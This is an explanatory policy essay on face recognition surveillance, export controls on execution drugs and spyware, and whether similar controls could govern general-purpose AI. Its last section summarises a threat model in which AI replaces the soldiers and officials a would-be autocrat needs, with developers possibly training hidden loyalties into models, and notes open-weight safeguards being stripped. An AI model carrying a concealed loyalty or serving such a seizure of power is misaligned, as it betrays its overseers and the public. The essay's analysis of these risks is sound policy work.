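The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, sued Clearview with several partners in 2020. Under the settlement of May 2022, Clearview may not give most private companies or individuals in the United States access to its database. It also agreed to stop serving Illinois's state and local police for five years. Clearview had already told a court in 2020 that it would drop its private customers, but Illinois residents were suing it at the time, so the law was probably a large part of the reason.

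After the lawsuits, Clearview could still carry on its main business of selling to federal agencies and to police outside Illinois. The company says its collection has since grown to tens of billions of images. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a contract with it in September 2025, according to a timeline by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Clearview had little cash, so the settlement of a separate class action, which a judge approved in March 2025, gave the victims a 23 per cent stake in the company, then worth about $52 million, rather than an immediate payment. They will get more money if Clearview does well selling searches of their faces.

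Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined Clearview about €90 million in total and ordered it to delete their residents' data, but the company has no office in the EU, disputes their authority and has not paid. The Illinois plaintiffs formally won less, but they could sue Clearview in a court whose orders it had to obey.

In August 2024 Illinois legislators reduced the penalties by limiting each person to one payment per company, however many times the company had scanned them. The state's supreme court had held in 2023 that every scan was a separate breach, which exposed employers that used fingerprint clocks to enormous claims.

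### Bridges and the growth of police scanning in Britain

South Wales Police scanned crowds with a van-mounted camera and compared each face with a watchlist. The police probably scanned Bridges twice in Cardiff, once while he was Christmas shopping in 2017 and once at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018. He was not on a watchlist, and the software would have deleted his data almost immediately.

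In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled on three grounds for Ed Bridges, who had challenged South Wales Police's use of live face recognition. The force's policy left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to send the camera van. Its assessment of the privacy risks was inadequate. It had also never properly checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. But the judges rejected his claim that the scanning was disproportionate, because each scan affected him only slightly.

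Police could therefore resume using face recognition once they had better paperwork. The College of Policing, which sets police standards, published national guidance in 2022, and Britain's national measurement laboratory tested the software for bias. Police then used it far more widely than the South Wales force had in its trials. London's Metropolitan Police reported scanning about three million faces in the year to September 2025.

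Parliament has still not passed a specific law. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), a response to a public consultation, the government commits to introducing one, with a new oversight body. Under the plans in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police could use the technology only when they believe wanted people may be in an area. The oversight body could ask a court to stop a force that refused to comply, though the government expects this to happen only in extreme cases. A separate code would cover shops' use of the technology.

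The government spent £11 million to triple the number of live face recognition vans in England and Wales before the law was in place. *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reported in October on rules under which immigration officers may also use the technology. The *Bridges* ruling made police scanning more orderly and may have made it easier to expand by settling how to do it lawfully.

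### The EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act bans police from identifying people in real time in public places, with three exceptions. Police may do so to search for missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or independent authority must approve each use beforehand, or within 24 hours if the case is urgent. Police may not use the exceptions until their country has passed a law allowing them.

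These limits apply to live identification. When police search recorded footage, the Act treats the software as "high-risk", so its makers and users must meet requirements on testing, records and human oversight. Police who use it to look for a suspect would normally need approval within 48 hours. Those requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists law enforcement among the areas affected. The amendment did not delay the bans on live identification and scraping, and it added two more, one on AI that makes child sexual abuse material and one on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent.

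In spring 2025, Hungary's parliament outlawed events such as the Budapest Pride march and let police use face recognition to identify attendees, who risked fines of about €500. Civil liberties groups argued that the police system worked fast enough to count as live rather than recorded face recognition, which would have made it illegal under the EU's AI Act. Nobody had settled the question by June, when more than 100,000 people marched. The police then announced that they would not fine the marchers, who were probably protected more by the size of the crowd than by the Act.

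The Act also excludes any system that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Software that police also use against ordinary crime stays within the Act. But governments are the first to decide what threatens national security, and they seldom publish enough for anyone to challenge their decisions. An intelligence service that watched a protest movement with its own software could fall outside the Act and be constrained only by national law and human rights courts.

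### Function creep in Flock's camera network

Function creep occurs when a system or its data comes to be used for purposes beyond the one it was approved for. It usually takes several decisions, each of which can look minor. An agency gathers data for a purpose that most people accept, then lets other agencies search it, by agreement or for payment. When an emergency or a new government gives one of those agencies a different aim, it already has access to the data.

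Flock Safety, an American company founded in 2017, makes cameras that read vehicles' licence plates, not faces. The widening use of its cameras is unusually easy to trace because the system logs searches. Towns bought the cameras to catch car thieves and find missing people. Each customer chose whether to share its data with named agencies, its whole state or the whole country. Sharing helped police follow stolen cars across county lines, and many departments agreed to it.

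Federal agencies began trying Flock's system long before the second Trump administration took office in January 2025 and began a campaign of mass deportation. Flock lists a trial with the FBI from July 2021 to July 2023, and others with agencies that deal with firearms and national parks. ICE had no contract with Flock, so during the deportation campaign its officers asked local police to run searches for them. Local police had made more than 4,000 searches for immigration purposes by May 2025, according to findings by the news site 404 Media cited in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported*.

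The Border Patrol also searched local police data directly in Washington state, where the law bars police from spending local resources on civil immigration enforcement. The University of Washington's Center for Human Rights (UWCHR) obtained search logs from police across the state through public-records requests. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (UWCHR, 2025) found that the Border Patrol had searched the data of at least 17 local agencies between May and August 2025. At least ten police departments had not explicitly authorised the searches. The researchers could not establish whether Flock had opened the network or officers had ticked a box for national sharing without understanding what it did.

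The new purposes extended beyond immigration. On 9 May 2025 a sheriff's officer in Texas searched cameras across the country for a woman, giving the reason "had an abortion, search for female". The search included cameras in Washington, where abortion is legal.

Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, said in June 2025 that sharing data was "a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision." At the time, Flock was running a trial with US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency. According to Flock's record, the trial lasted from 9 May to 24 August, which matches the dates of the searches in the Washington logs. In August Langley admitted to the trial, paused all federal trials and promised to keep federal users out of statewide and national searches. The Record reported that the sharing in Illinois had broken state law.

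The promise did not prevent all federal access, since a local officer could still search on a federal agent's behalf. Early in 2026, police in Mountain View, California, also discovered that an old national setting, which Flock had switched on without telling them, had let several federal agencies search the city's data, according to a police oversight document from the City of Berkeley (2026).

State law failed to prevent most of this, but public-records law and the search logs exposed it, and voters then put pressure on their councils. TechSpot reported that Secure Justice, a campaign group, had counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026. More dropped it that November, including Grand Blanc Township in Michigan, which voted five to two. Crow's Nest's *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026) lists the decisions made the week of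 that vote.

These departures involve a small share of Flock's customers. More than 5,000 police agencies used Flock in early 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026). The company had over 80,000 cameras in October 2025. By August 2026 it had more than 120,000, scanning over 20 billion vehicles a month, according to a letter from Senator Josh Hawley, who is investigating the company (Fortune (2026)). The network thus grew by about half during the scandal. When a town leaves, Flock cameras in neighbouring towns can still scan its residents' cars.

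### From airports to the street

American immigration agents' use of face recognition grew in a similar way, but towns and states had fewer chances to refuse it. CBP had built a system to compare travellers' faces with government photographs as they entered or left the country. In 2025 ICE began using Mobile Fortify, an app that, as 404 Media put it, "turned that capability inwards". An agent points a phone at someone in the street, and the app looks for a match in government records.

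People cannot refuse the scan. An internal privacy document from February 2025 states that ICE keeps the pictures for 15 years, even when they match nothing, and that agents may photograph people regardless of citizenship. By February 2026 agents had used the app about 100,000 times. The magazine *WIRED* found that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs both agencies, had approved the app after dismantling its central privacy reviews and removing its department-wide limits on face recognition. Those limits were internal policy, so the government could remove them without changing a law.

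A second app, launched in September 2025, lets local police who work with ICE scan the faces of people they stop and compare them with more than 250 million records. About 1,300 police agencies take part in the programme the app was made for, according to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026). It is unclear how many of them use the app, or whether an officer needs a reason to stop someone before taking a picture.

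The purpose of face recognition also widened. In June 2026 the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, acknowledged to Congress that his department (DHS) had used it on protesters. The department had found that some people at a protest outside a detention centre in Newark, New Jersey, had also been at protests in Oregon. DHS says its methods are constitutional and respect civil liberties, and has repeatedly denied keeping a database of protesters.

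Four people who observed immigration arrests in Maine are suing over how agents treated them. Agents photographed observers' faces and licence plates, threatened to put observers on a terrorism watchlist and led some of them to their own homes, according to the *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026). One agent made an entry about a plaintiff, Carlyn Williams, in an investigative database, and border officers later detained her and her spouse. The two have stopped observing arrests. This is the plaintiffs' account, and the government told the court earlier in the year that a few agents had made empty threats in violation of department policy. The judge refused emergency relief on that record, but the plaintiffs now cite testimony from the department's witness that leading observers home was within agents' authority.

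If the plaintiffs are right, this use was coercive, even without an arrest. In a separate suit, three observers say DHS recorded them and then cancelled their membership of its schemes for faster border checks (Raw Story, *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces*, 2026).

None of the older American safeguards applied to these agents. San Francisco's ban exempts federal agencies, and Illinois's privacy law exempts governments. Illinois and Chicago have sued DHS over the app, according to Just Futures Law (2026), an advocacy group, but they must rely on other laws.

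### What police gain, and whom they wrongly arrest

Police find people with these tools. London's force credited live face recognition with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, about one for every 3,000 faces scanned. According to the Home Office, a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests, including of people wanted for rape and kidnap. Flock says its cameras helped with about a million investigations in a year and helped find about 10,000 missing people (Axios, *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, 2026). Even critics such as Epstein accept that some of these tools have valid police uses (*AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, written for the ACLU of Massachusetts, 2026).

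Such counts do not show how many of the suspects or missing people police would have found anyway. The Home Office said that crime in Croydon fell by 10.5 per cent from the year before, but it gave no figure for a similar area without cameras, so the fall might have had nothing to do with them. A day without a match is equally weak evidence against the cameras. Police in Norwich scanned more than 7,000 people in November 2026 without a match, but at London's rate they could have expected only about two arrests.

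Better comparisons are scarce. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues followed 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020 and found that serious violence and homicide fell after police adopted face recognition, relative to cities that had not adopted it. Police chose when to adopt it, however, so their departments may have been improving in other ways at the same time. In a randomised trial of plate readers, published in 2011, Cynthia Lum and colleagues found that patrols with the readers did not reduce crime at the Virginia trouble spots they visited, though a few patrol cars may achieve less than a national network of fixed cameras. It is reasonable to believe that face recognition helps police solve some serious crimes, but much less certain that it reduces crime overall.

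Wrongful arrests involving face recognition usually happen when detectives treat a possible match as proof. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches, because software had matched his old driving-licence photograph to a blurred picture from a shop camera. They held him for about 30 hours. In 2024 Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would not arrest anyone based only on a face match, or on an identity parade that was itself based only on a face match. By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had counted at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States, and most of those arrested were Black. It also found that 15 police departments had arrested people identified by face recognition without any independent evidence against them.

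Eight is a minimum, because police often do not tell defendants that they used the software. Without a record of all searches, nobody can calculate an error rate. London's live system appears more accurate, with ten false alerts in about three million scans, though eight of them involved Black people. How police check a result matters at least as much as the software, since a false alert in London normally leads to a conversation in the street, while an American detective's false match can lead to a warrant. Immigration agents in the field have little time to check matches, and ICE has detained people whom the software wrongly identified, according to Clare Garvie, a policing researcher at New York University.

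### Avoided or only slowed

Democracies have used face recognition coercively, and most did not try to avoid doing so, since many voters want police to use it to catch wanted criminals. The harder test is whether governments prevented its use against protesters and critics.

*The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026), by the campaign group Privacy International, groups Britain with Brazil and Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories in its chapter on face recognition, which covers protests. Their situations differ greatly. South Wales Police scanned the crowd at the arms fair for people on a watchlist, and Bridges was able to take them to court and win. Amnesty International documented in 2023 that Israeli forces in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank, have used face recognition at checkpoints to decide which Palestinians may pass. Those Palestinians live under military rule and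 cannot vote for the government that controls the cameras. Still, in either place, people who fear recognition may stay away from a protest, and the authorities could later add organisers to a watchlist that now holds only wanted criminals.

The evidence fits the institutional account better than the idea that the technology determines its own use. With similar software, police ran almost no searches in San Francisco and thousands in New York, while British police expanded their use of it under set rules. But the restrictions worked better against companies and city police than against national agencies, which have the most power to coerce. Lawmakers in San Francisco and Illinois had no power to bind federal agents, whereas the EU's governments chose to exempt national security.

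The laws therefore slowed the spread of face recognition, and the delay had some value. It gave Detroit time to learn from its mistakes and British courts time to demand tests for bias. It did less to prepare for a change of government. Americans gave CBP their photographs to get through an airport, under administrations that had not proposed to scan protesters. A picture that an agent takes in 2026 will stay in the system until 2041, through four more presidential elections, and the winners can decide how to use it.

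## Sellers: export controls, lawsuits and refusals to supply

The laws and rulings on face recognition mostly restricted its users. Governments and companies can also act before a technology reaches its users. A government can impose an end-use control, which restricts a sale because of what the buyer will do with the item, and a company can refuse the order.

The usual objection to export controls and refusals to supply is that somebody else will sell the same thing. Whether that happens depends mainly on how many suppliers exist, how good the buyer's next-best option is, and whether a seller can tell what the buyer will do with the product. All three worked against the American limits on encryption exports, since foreign programmers could write equally strong ciphers and nobody could tell a dissident's email program from a smuggler's. The quantity needed also matters, because an army that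 wants a thousand tonnes of a chemical needs a large factory to cooperate, while a prison can get six vials of a drug from one willing pharmacist.

### Execution drugs

Hospitals treat patients with the same drugs that US prisons use in executions. Executions are a good place to apply this test because each one is on public record and the drug makers announced their refusals to supply prisons.

Until 2010, nearly every state with the death penalty used the same three drugs for lethal injections, starting with the anaesthetic sodium thiopental. Only one company, Hospira, made thiopental in the United States, and that year its supply ran short. The Death Penalty Information Center's *National Shortage of Drug for Lethal Injections Leads to Stays of Execution* records early delays to executions in Kentucky and Oklahoma. Hospira planned to move production to its plant in Italy, but the Italian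 authorities wanted a guarantee that none of the drug would be used in executions. Hospira could not give one, and in January 2011 it stopped making thiopental, which also cut off the supply to American hospitals.

*Courts, Culture, and the Lethal Injection Stalemate* (Berger, 2020) recounts that prison officials in several American states bought or tried to buy thiopental from Dream Pharma, which operated out of a driving school in London. Britain then restricted exports, and in 2011 federal drug enforcement agents seized imported thiopental from six states that had no import permit. Nebraska later paid a salesman in India $54,400 for drugs that never arrived.

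The states' better option was pentobarbital, another sedative. They carried out 43 executions in 2011, all by lethal injection, so the loss of thiopental had delayed most states by months at worst. Lundbeck, the Danish company that made pentobarbital, objected to its use in executions, but a spokeswoman said that "from a legal perspective, we can't control that", according to Scientific American's *Death-Row Drug Dilemma*. Lundbeck sold to wholesalers and could not see who bought from them. But within months it changed its distribution system so that it could screen out prisons.

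In December 2011 the European Commission extended an existing EU regulation on goods for torture and capital punishment to cover certain anaesthetics (*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 1352/2011*, 2011). Exporters to countries with the death penalty now had to give assurances that the drugs would not be used in executions, according to DW's *Capital punishment* (2011). The possibility of further controls also affected executions. In 2013 Missouri planned to execute a prisoner with propofol. It was the standard anaesthetic in American hospitals, and most of the supply came from Europe. Doctors feared that the EU would restrict its export, and the governor called off the execution. Missouri switched to pentobarbital and executed ten people the following year.

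More than twenty companies eventually restricted drug sales for executions. One investment firm sold a $70 million stake in the drug maker Mylan because Mylan could not promise to keep its products from being used in executions. *Lethal Injection Then and Now* (Lain, 2026) reports that Pfizer's 2016 controls ended the last legal way to get the big manufacturers' drugs for executions.

Gibson and Lain (2015), in *Death Penalty Drugs*, argue that foreign opposition to the death penalty affected American prisons through the market. Berger thinks this gives European governments too much credit, because companies also worried about their reputations and investors. He notes that Abbott Laboratories objected to the use of its thiopental in executions as early as 2001, but states kept using the drug for another nine years. Objections seem to have had little effect until makers controlled distribution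 or governments blocked shipments.

### What the states did instead

Many states turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix small batches of drugs to order and are exempt from much federal regulation. In 2015 inspectors found that an Oklahoma pharmacy that had supplied drugs for Missouri's executions had violated nearly two thousand state guidelines. Pharmacists' professional bodies discouraged their members from taking part, so legislators passed laws to keep suppliers' names secret. South Carolina's officials had failed for years to find a seller, but they obtained pentobarbital within months of the state passing a secrecy law in 2023.

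Other states tried new drug combinations. Arizona, Ohio and Oklahoma all botched executions in 2014, and each then stopped carrying them out for years. Arkansas misled a supplier into thinking the drugs were for medical use, then executed four men in about a week in April 2017, before the drugs expired.

Some states gave up on lethal injection drugs and turned to other methods. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in January 2024. Louisiana used nitrogen in 2025, after 15 years without an execution, according to Death Penalty Focus' *14 people have been executed in eight states so far this year*. In July 2026 the firing squad became Idaho's main method, and the state had built a chamber for it at a cost of almost $1 million. The Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI’s 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) also reports that a federal judge ruled Alabama's nitrogen protocol unconstitutional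 in June. The state then said it would give that prisoner a lethal injection. Boynton (2025), in *The Surprising Cause of Increasingly Horrific Executions*, blames the harsher methods partly on the success of death penalty opponents. Harsher methods did follow that success, though legislators chose them.

| Period | Executions in each year | Supply |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2013 | 46, 43, 43, 39 | Thiopental runs out; states switch to pentobarbital; EU control begins |
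| 2014–2016 | 35, 28, 20 | New drug combinations fail; Pfizer closes the last major legal source |
| 2017–2021 | 23, 25, 22, 17, 11 | States rely on secret suppliers; pandemic from 2020 |
| 2022–2024 | 18, 24, 25 | First use of nitrogen |
| 2025 | 47 | Florida alone executes 19 people |
| 2026, to 20 November | 39 | Indiana pays $275,000 for six vials |

The figures up to 2025 come from a fact sheet by the Death Penalty Information Center (2026). *Map of States With Most Executions* (Miller and Mesa, 2026) reports 153 executions since the start of 2022, and the last figure is that total minus the figures for 2022 to 2025.

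The refusals probably caused only part of the fall in executions from 46 in 2010 to 11 in 2021. Executions had already fallen by more than half from 98 in 1999, and juries were imposing fewer death sentences. Texas offers a rough comparison, because it found drugs throughout the 2010s. It executed 71 people from 2010 to 2014 and 49 in the next five years, a fall of 31 per cent. In the rest of the country the number fell from 135 to 69, or 49 per cent. If it had fallen at the same rate as in Texas, there would have been about 93 executions in the second period, 24 more than there were. Shortages probably account for some of those 24, but so do court rulings and governors who suspended executions for other reasons. Texas might also have executed more people if drugs had been easier to buy.

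The rise in executions in 2025 had little to do with supply. Florida's governor alone decides when to sign a death warrant, and he signed far more that year. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Report Examines Florida's Unprecedented Execution Pace and Trends in 2025*, the other states together executed 28 people, compared with 25 in the whole country the year before. The center's director, quoted in Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026), attributed the national increase to the Trump administration's enthusiasm and some state officials' willingness to go along with it.

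Indiana's latest execution shows that a determined buyer can get execution drugs, but at a high price. Smith (2026), in *Indiana plans to proceed with execution after botched Tennessee attempt*, reported that on 3 October 2026 the state had no drugs for an execution on 5 November. Six vials of pentobarbital arrived on 29 October, and the execution went ahead on time. The vials cost $275,000, about thirty times the $9,000 that the prisoner's lawyers say a hospital would pay, according to Rahman (2026) in *Indiana executes murderer with drug linked to pharmacy facing state probe*. The lawyers used a badly redacted invoice to trace the drug to a pharmacy that may lose its licence, but officials have not confirmed the link.

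Secrecy about suppliers also makes it harder to find out why an execution failed. In September 2026 Christa Pike survived two doses of pentobarbital when Tennessee tried to execute her. Her lawyers think the drug pooled in her arms, which would suggest that the needles were more likely at fault than the supplier. The state is trying to stop the lawyers from examining the drug because an examination would reveal who sold it (CBS News' *Tennessee moves to prevent Christa Pike's attorneys from examining drug* (2026)).

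### Export controls on spyware

Commercial spyware lets a government secretly read the contents of someone's phone. Police have used it against drug traffickers and terrorists, and governments have also used it against journalists, lawyers and political opponents.

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had coordinated limits on encryption, added two kinds of surveillance product to its list: systems for creating and running "intrusion software", and equipment for monitoring internet traffic across a whole network. Members agree on the list, but each government writes its own rules and decides which sales to license.

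Security researchers objected that the new text described what the software did rather than what it was for. People who test a bank's defences need tools that resemble an intruder's. They also report flaws to companies abroad, and on a broad reading of the text some of those reports would have needed an export licence. The US Commerce Department received more than 250 comments on its draft rule in 2015, most of them critical, and withdrew it. That year Hewlett-Packard dropped its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal uncertainty. In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted reporting flaws and responding to cyberattacks, and the United States issued its rule in October 2021.

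The chemical weapons treaty had avoided this problem by defining weapons by purpose, and the EU's 2021 rule on surveillance goods meant for repression moved toward the same approach. But a rule about purpose depends on officials who want to enforce it. In November 2021, two months after the regulation took effect, Greece granted export licences to Intellexa, a spyware company, and officials later acknowledged that one sale was to Madagascar. German prosecutors were much tougher on FinFisher, a Munich company they suspected of selling to Turkey without a licence. They seized money from its accounts and, after it went out of business in 2022, charged four former managers in 2023.

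### NSO Group in court and on the blacklist

On 3 November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the spyware Pegasus, on its Entity List. American companies now needed a licence to sell technology to NSO and could expect a refusal. The listing did not restrict NSO's own sales, but it damaged the business. NSO laid off about a hundred employees in 2022, and L3Harris, an American defence contractor, dropped its plan to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected. In October 2025 American investors took control of NSO, which had been worth about $1 billion in 2019, for a reported sum in the tens of millions of dollars.

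Meta's WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 of its users. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. That October Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive award to about $4 million because she found it excessive, but she also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). The injunction was potentially the heavier penalty, since spyware that has to avoid the world's most popular messaging app is worth less to customers.

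Enforcing the injunction has proved difficult. In June 2026 Meta accused NSO of breaking it, saying that WhatsApp had detected and blocked new attempts to trick its users (The News International, 2026, *Meta launches legal battle against NSO*). In October Hamilton declined to hold NSO in contempt. WhatsApp had relied on one of Meta's own investigators and withheld details, which the judge called "a calculated risk" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). WhatsApp may have had good reason to withhold them, because explaining in open court how it catches intruders would also show them how to avoid detection.

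People whose phones NSO's customers hacked have had less success in court. Journalists at El Faro, a Central American news organisation, sued NSO in California, where a judge dismissed their case for the second time on 30 September 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* says the journalists will appeal.

### The spyware market since the listing

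The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published its first dataset on the spyware industry in *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (Roberts, Herr and colleagues, 2024). It covered 435 companies, investors and individuals in 42 countries, with data up to 2023. The second edition extended the data to 2024 and covered 561 in 46 countries. The number of American investors rose from 11 to 31, according to The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024*. The security writer Schneier quotes a starting figure of 12 in *Surveying the Global Spyware Market*.

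These counts include suppliers, holding companies and former employees, and some of the increase may come from better searching, so they do not show that governments hacked more phones. The rise in American investors is harder to dismiss. Americans put money into the industry faster than before, even though the United States had blacklisted NSO and several of its rivals.

In December 2024 an American private equity firm bought Paragon, an Israeli spyware company that said it sold only to democracies, reportedly for at least $500 million. Weeks later WhatsApp announced that someone had used Paragon's spyware to target about 90 people, including journalists. Paragon ended its contracts with Italy, where several of the targets lived. In August 2025 the American immigration agency ICE revived a $2 million contract with Paragon that the previous administration had suspended.

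Buyers can also choose substitutes. In 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that India was looking for a less notorious product than Pegasus and would spend up to $120 million. Sales also pass through brokers and resellers, which are the subject of an Atlantic Council brief, *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026). According to *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026), some of these middlemen arranged deals that export controls would otherwise have prevented. A reseller can hide the final customer from both the manufacturer and the licensing office.

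The customers' side of the market looks easier to control. Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment found that 74 governments bought spyware or phone-searching tools from private firms between 2011 and 2023, 56 of them from firms based in Israel or connected to it. Israel can therefore restrict much of this trade through its export licences. In November 2021, Israeli newspapers reported that the defence ministry had cut the list of countries eligible for cyber exports from 102 to 37. That may have done more than the American listing to keep spyware from repressive governments, although some Israeli founders had already set up companies elsewhere. Feldstein and Kot's inventory covers only purchases that became public, so it cannot show which measure had more effect.

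### The pauses of June 2020

In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on police face recognition within four days of one another, although no law required them to.

IBM said it had stopped offering general-purpose face recognition. It had little of this business to lose, and in 2023 it signed a £54.7 million contract with Britain's Home Office for a biometrics system that was to include face matching. IBM said this was not the mass surveillance it had opposed. Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its face recognition software, Rekognition, and extended it indefinitely in May 2021. Microsoft promised not to sell face recognition to American police until Congress passed a law on the technology. Congress had not done so by 2024, when Microsoft added a similar ban to the terms of one of its AI services.

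The pauses lasted much longer than the public mood behind them, but they affected few police forces. Microsoft said it had no police customers for facial recognition. Amazon's best-known police customer, a sheriff's office in Oregon, stopped using Rekognition, for which it had paid a few dollars a month. Most forces already bought from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and DataWorks Plus, whose system produced the false match that led to Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit. Clearview AI openly sought police customers after the larger companies withdrew. By its own account, it had run nearly a million searches for American police by early 2023 and about two million by early 2024.

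This was a weak refusal by the substitution test, because many suppliers remained and the best of them were at least as accurate as the companies that left. The pauses may have helped legislators who wanted restrictions that year, since it was harder to call a ban extreme when Amazon had stopped selling, but their effect is difficult to separate from that of the protests.

### Displacement or delay

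Refusals moved business to less careful sellers. For execution drugs, prisons turned from Pfizer to pharmacies that had failed inspections, and police could use Clearview's facial recognition instead of Amazon's. Hospira's decision to stop making thiopental, an anesthetic, also hurt patients. Someone who cares only about the quality of the supplier could reasonably conclude that the careful firms should have kept selling and set conditions.

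But the replacements were often slow or expensive. Louisiana went 15 years without an execution, Indiana paid thirty times the hospital price, and NSO lost most of its value. Price alone seldom stops a government, which may already have spent far more than $275,000 on a capital trial and its appeals. Refusals had a larger effect where officials were unsure about continuing. Berger observes that politicians in states with lukewarm support for the death penalty have little reason to search hard for drugs. In Ohio, Governor Mike DeWine has repeatedly postponed executions, partly because manufacturers might stop selling the state medicines for patients if it used their drugs in executions. Florida and Texas faced the same refusals and continued to execute prisoners.

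The value of a delay also depends on what can happen during it. According to research cited by the Death Penalty Information Center, the most likely outcome of an American death sentence is that a court overturns it and the prisoner receives a lesser sentence. A few years without execution drugs can therefore save a prisoner's life, even if the state eventually finds a supplier. A delay helps a journalist much less if a government that cannot buy Pegasus hacks her phone with another tool six months later.

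## General-purpose AI: which of these forces apply

A prison has to buy new drugs for every execution, so suppliers get repeated chances to refuse, but a government that already has a general-purpose AI model can put it to a new use by typing different instructions. A language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks, can both summarise hospital records and sort intercepted messages. Researchers could follow the spread of face recognition in China through police contracts, but they can learn little from a contract for a language model about what the buyer will do with it.

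### Hard to distinguish and used everywhere

Military and civilian uses of general-purpose AI look alike, and armies and businesses have both adopted it widely. Vaynman and Volpe therefore put AI in the "dead zone", where they expect arms control to fail. They think whatever marks a system as military will lie deep in its code, where governments would not let inspectors look.

Governments can fall back on regulating use instead of possession, as the Geneva Protocol did with gas. A ban on using weapons that choose and kill people without human control would be one such rule. It would not require inspections, but other countries could respond only after someone had broken it. They would also need evidence that software, not an officer, had picked the target, and the damage from a strike would not show this.

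### Chips, data centres and developers

AI has chokepoints. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia designs most of the ones that AI developers use. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of these chips, in a data centre that is hard to hide because it may need as much electricity as a city. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes several proposals that treat chips the way nuclear treaties treat uranium and plutonium, as a physical ingredient that governments can count and withhold.

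The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022, with mixed results. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. A government that controls a chokepoint may also decide to loosen its restrictions in exchange for revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China one of its better chips, the H200, if the US government got a quarter of the revenue.

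Chips also limit who can build a leading model more than who can use one. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can watch for abuse and close accounts. Other developers publish the weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run the model and remove its safeguards without going through the developer. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones.

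In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably run from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT for help with a tool to monitor protests in Western countries. OpenAI noticed because the users had typed their requests into its service. But the tool appeared to run on a version of Llama, a model that Meta had published, so OpenAI could not shut it down.

Even developers of closed models have little control over the customers with the most power to coerce. Armies and intelligence agencies can run models on their own secure networks, where the developer does not see what they ask.

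### Whether coercion still needs many people

Rulers have always needed other people to read letters, guard checkpoints and fire on crowds, and those people could refuse. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 demonstrators marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, and the security forces waiting there did not shoot.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this check. A leader who wants to seize or keep power needs enough soldiers, officials and workers to go along. If AI systems could do their jobs, the leader would no longer need their consent. The systems might be openly loyal to one person, or a developer might train a hidden loyalty into them. A small group might also keep the most capable systems to itself. Similarly, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic,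 wrote in a January 2026 essay that autocrats have had to rely on people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how cruel most people are willing to be.

The argument is most convincing for surveillance, which is largely clerical work. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and nearly twice as many informers to watch a population of 16 million. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) argues that modern agencies have collected far more data than they could analyse. When Congress asked the NSA what its mass data collection had achieved, the agency could point only to finding an $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Language models can now read what agencies collect and link an anonymous account to a name by comparing the account with data that agencies buy.

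But the NSA's poor results may have had another cause, since searching for people as rare as terrorists produces mostly false alarms. A government's critics are easier to find, because they are common and many write under their own names. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* cites reports from early 2025 that American officials were using AI to review foreign students' social media accounts and decide whose visas to revoke.

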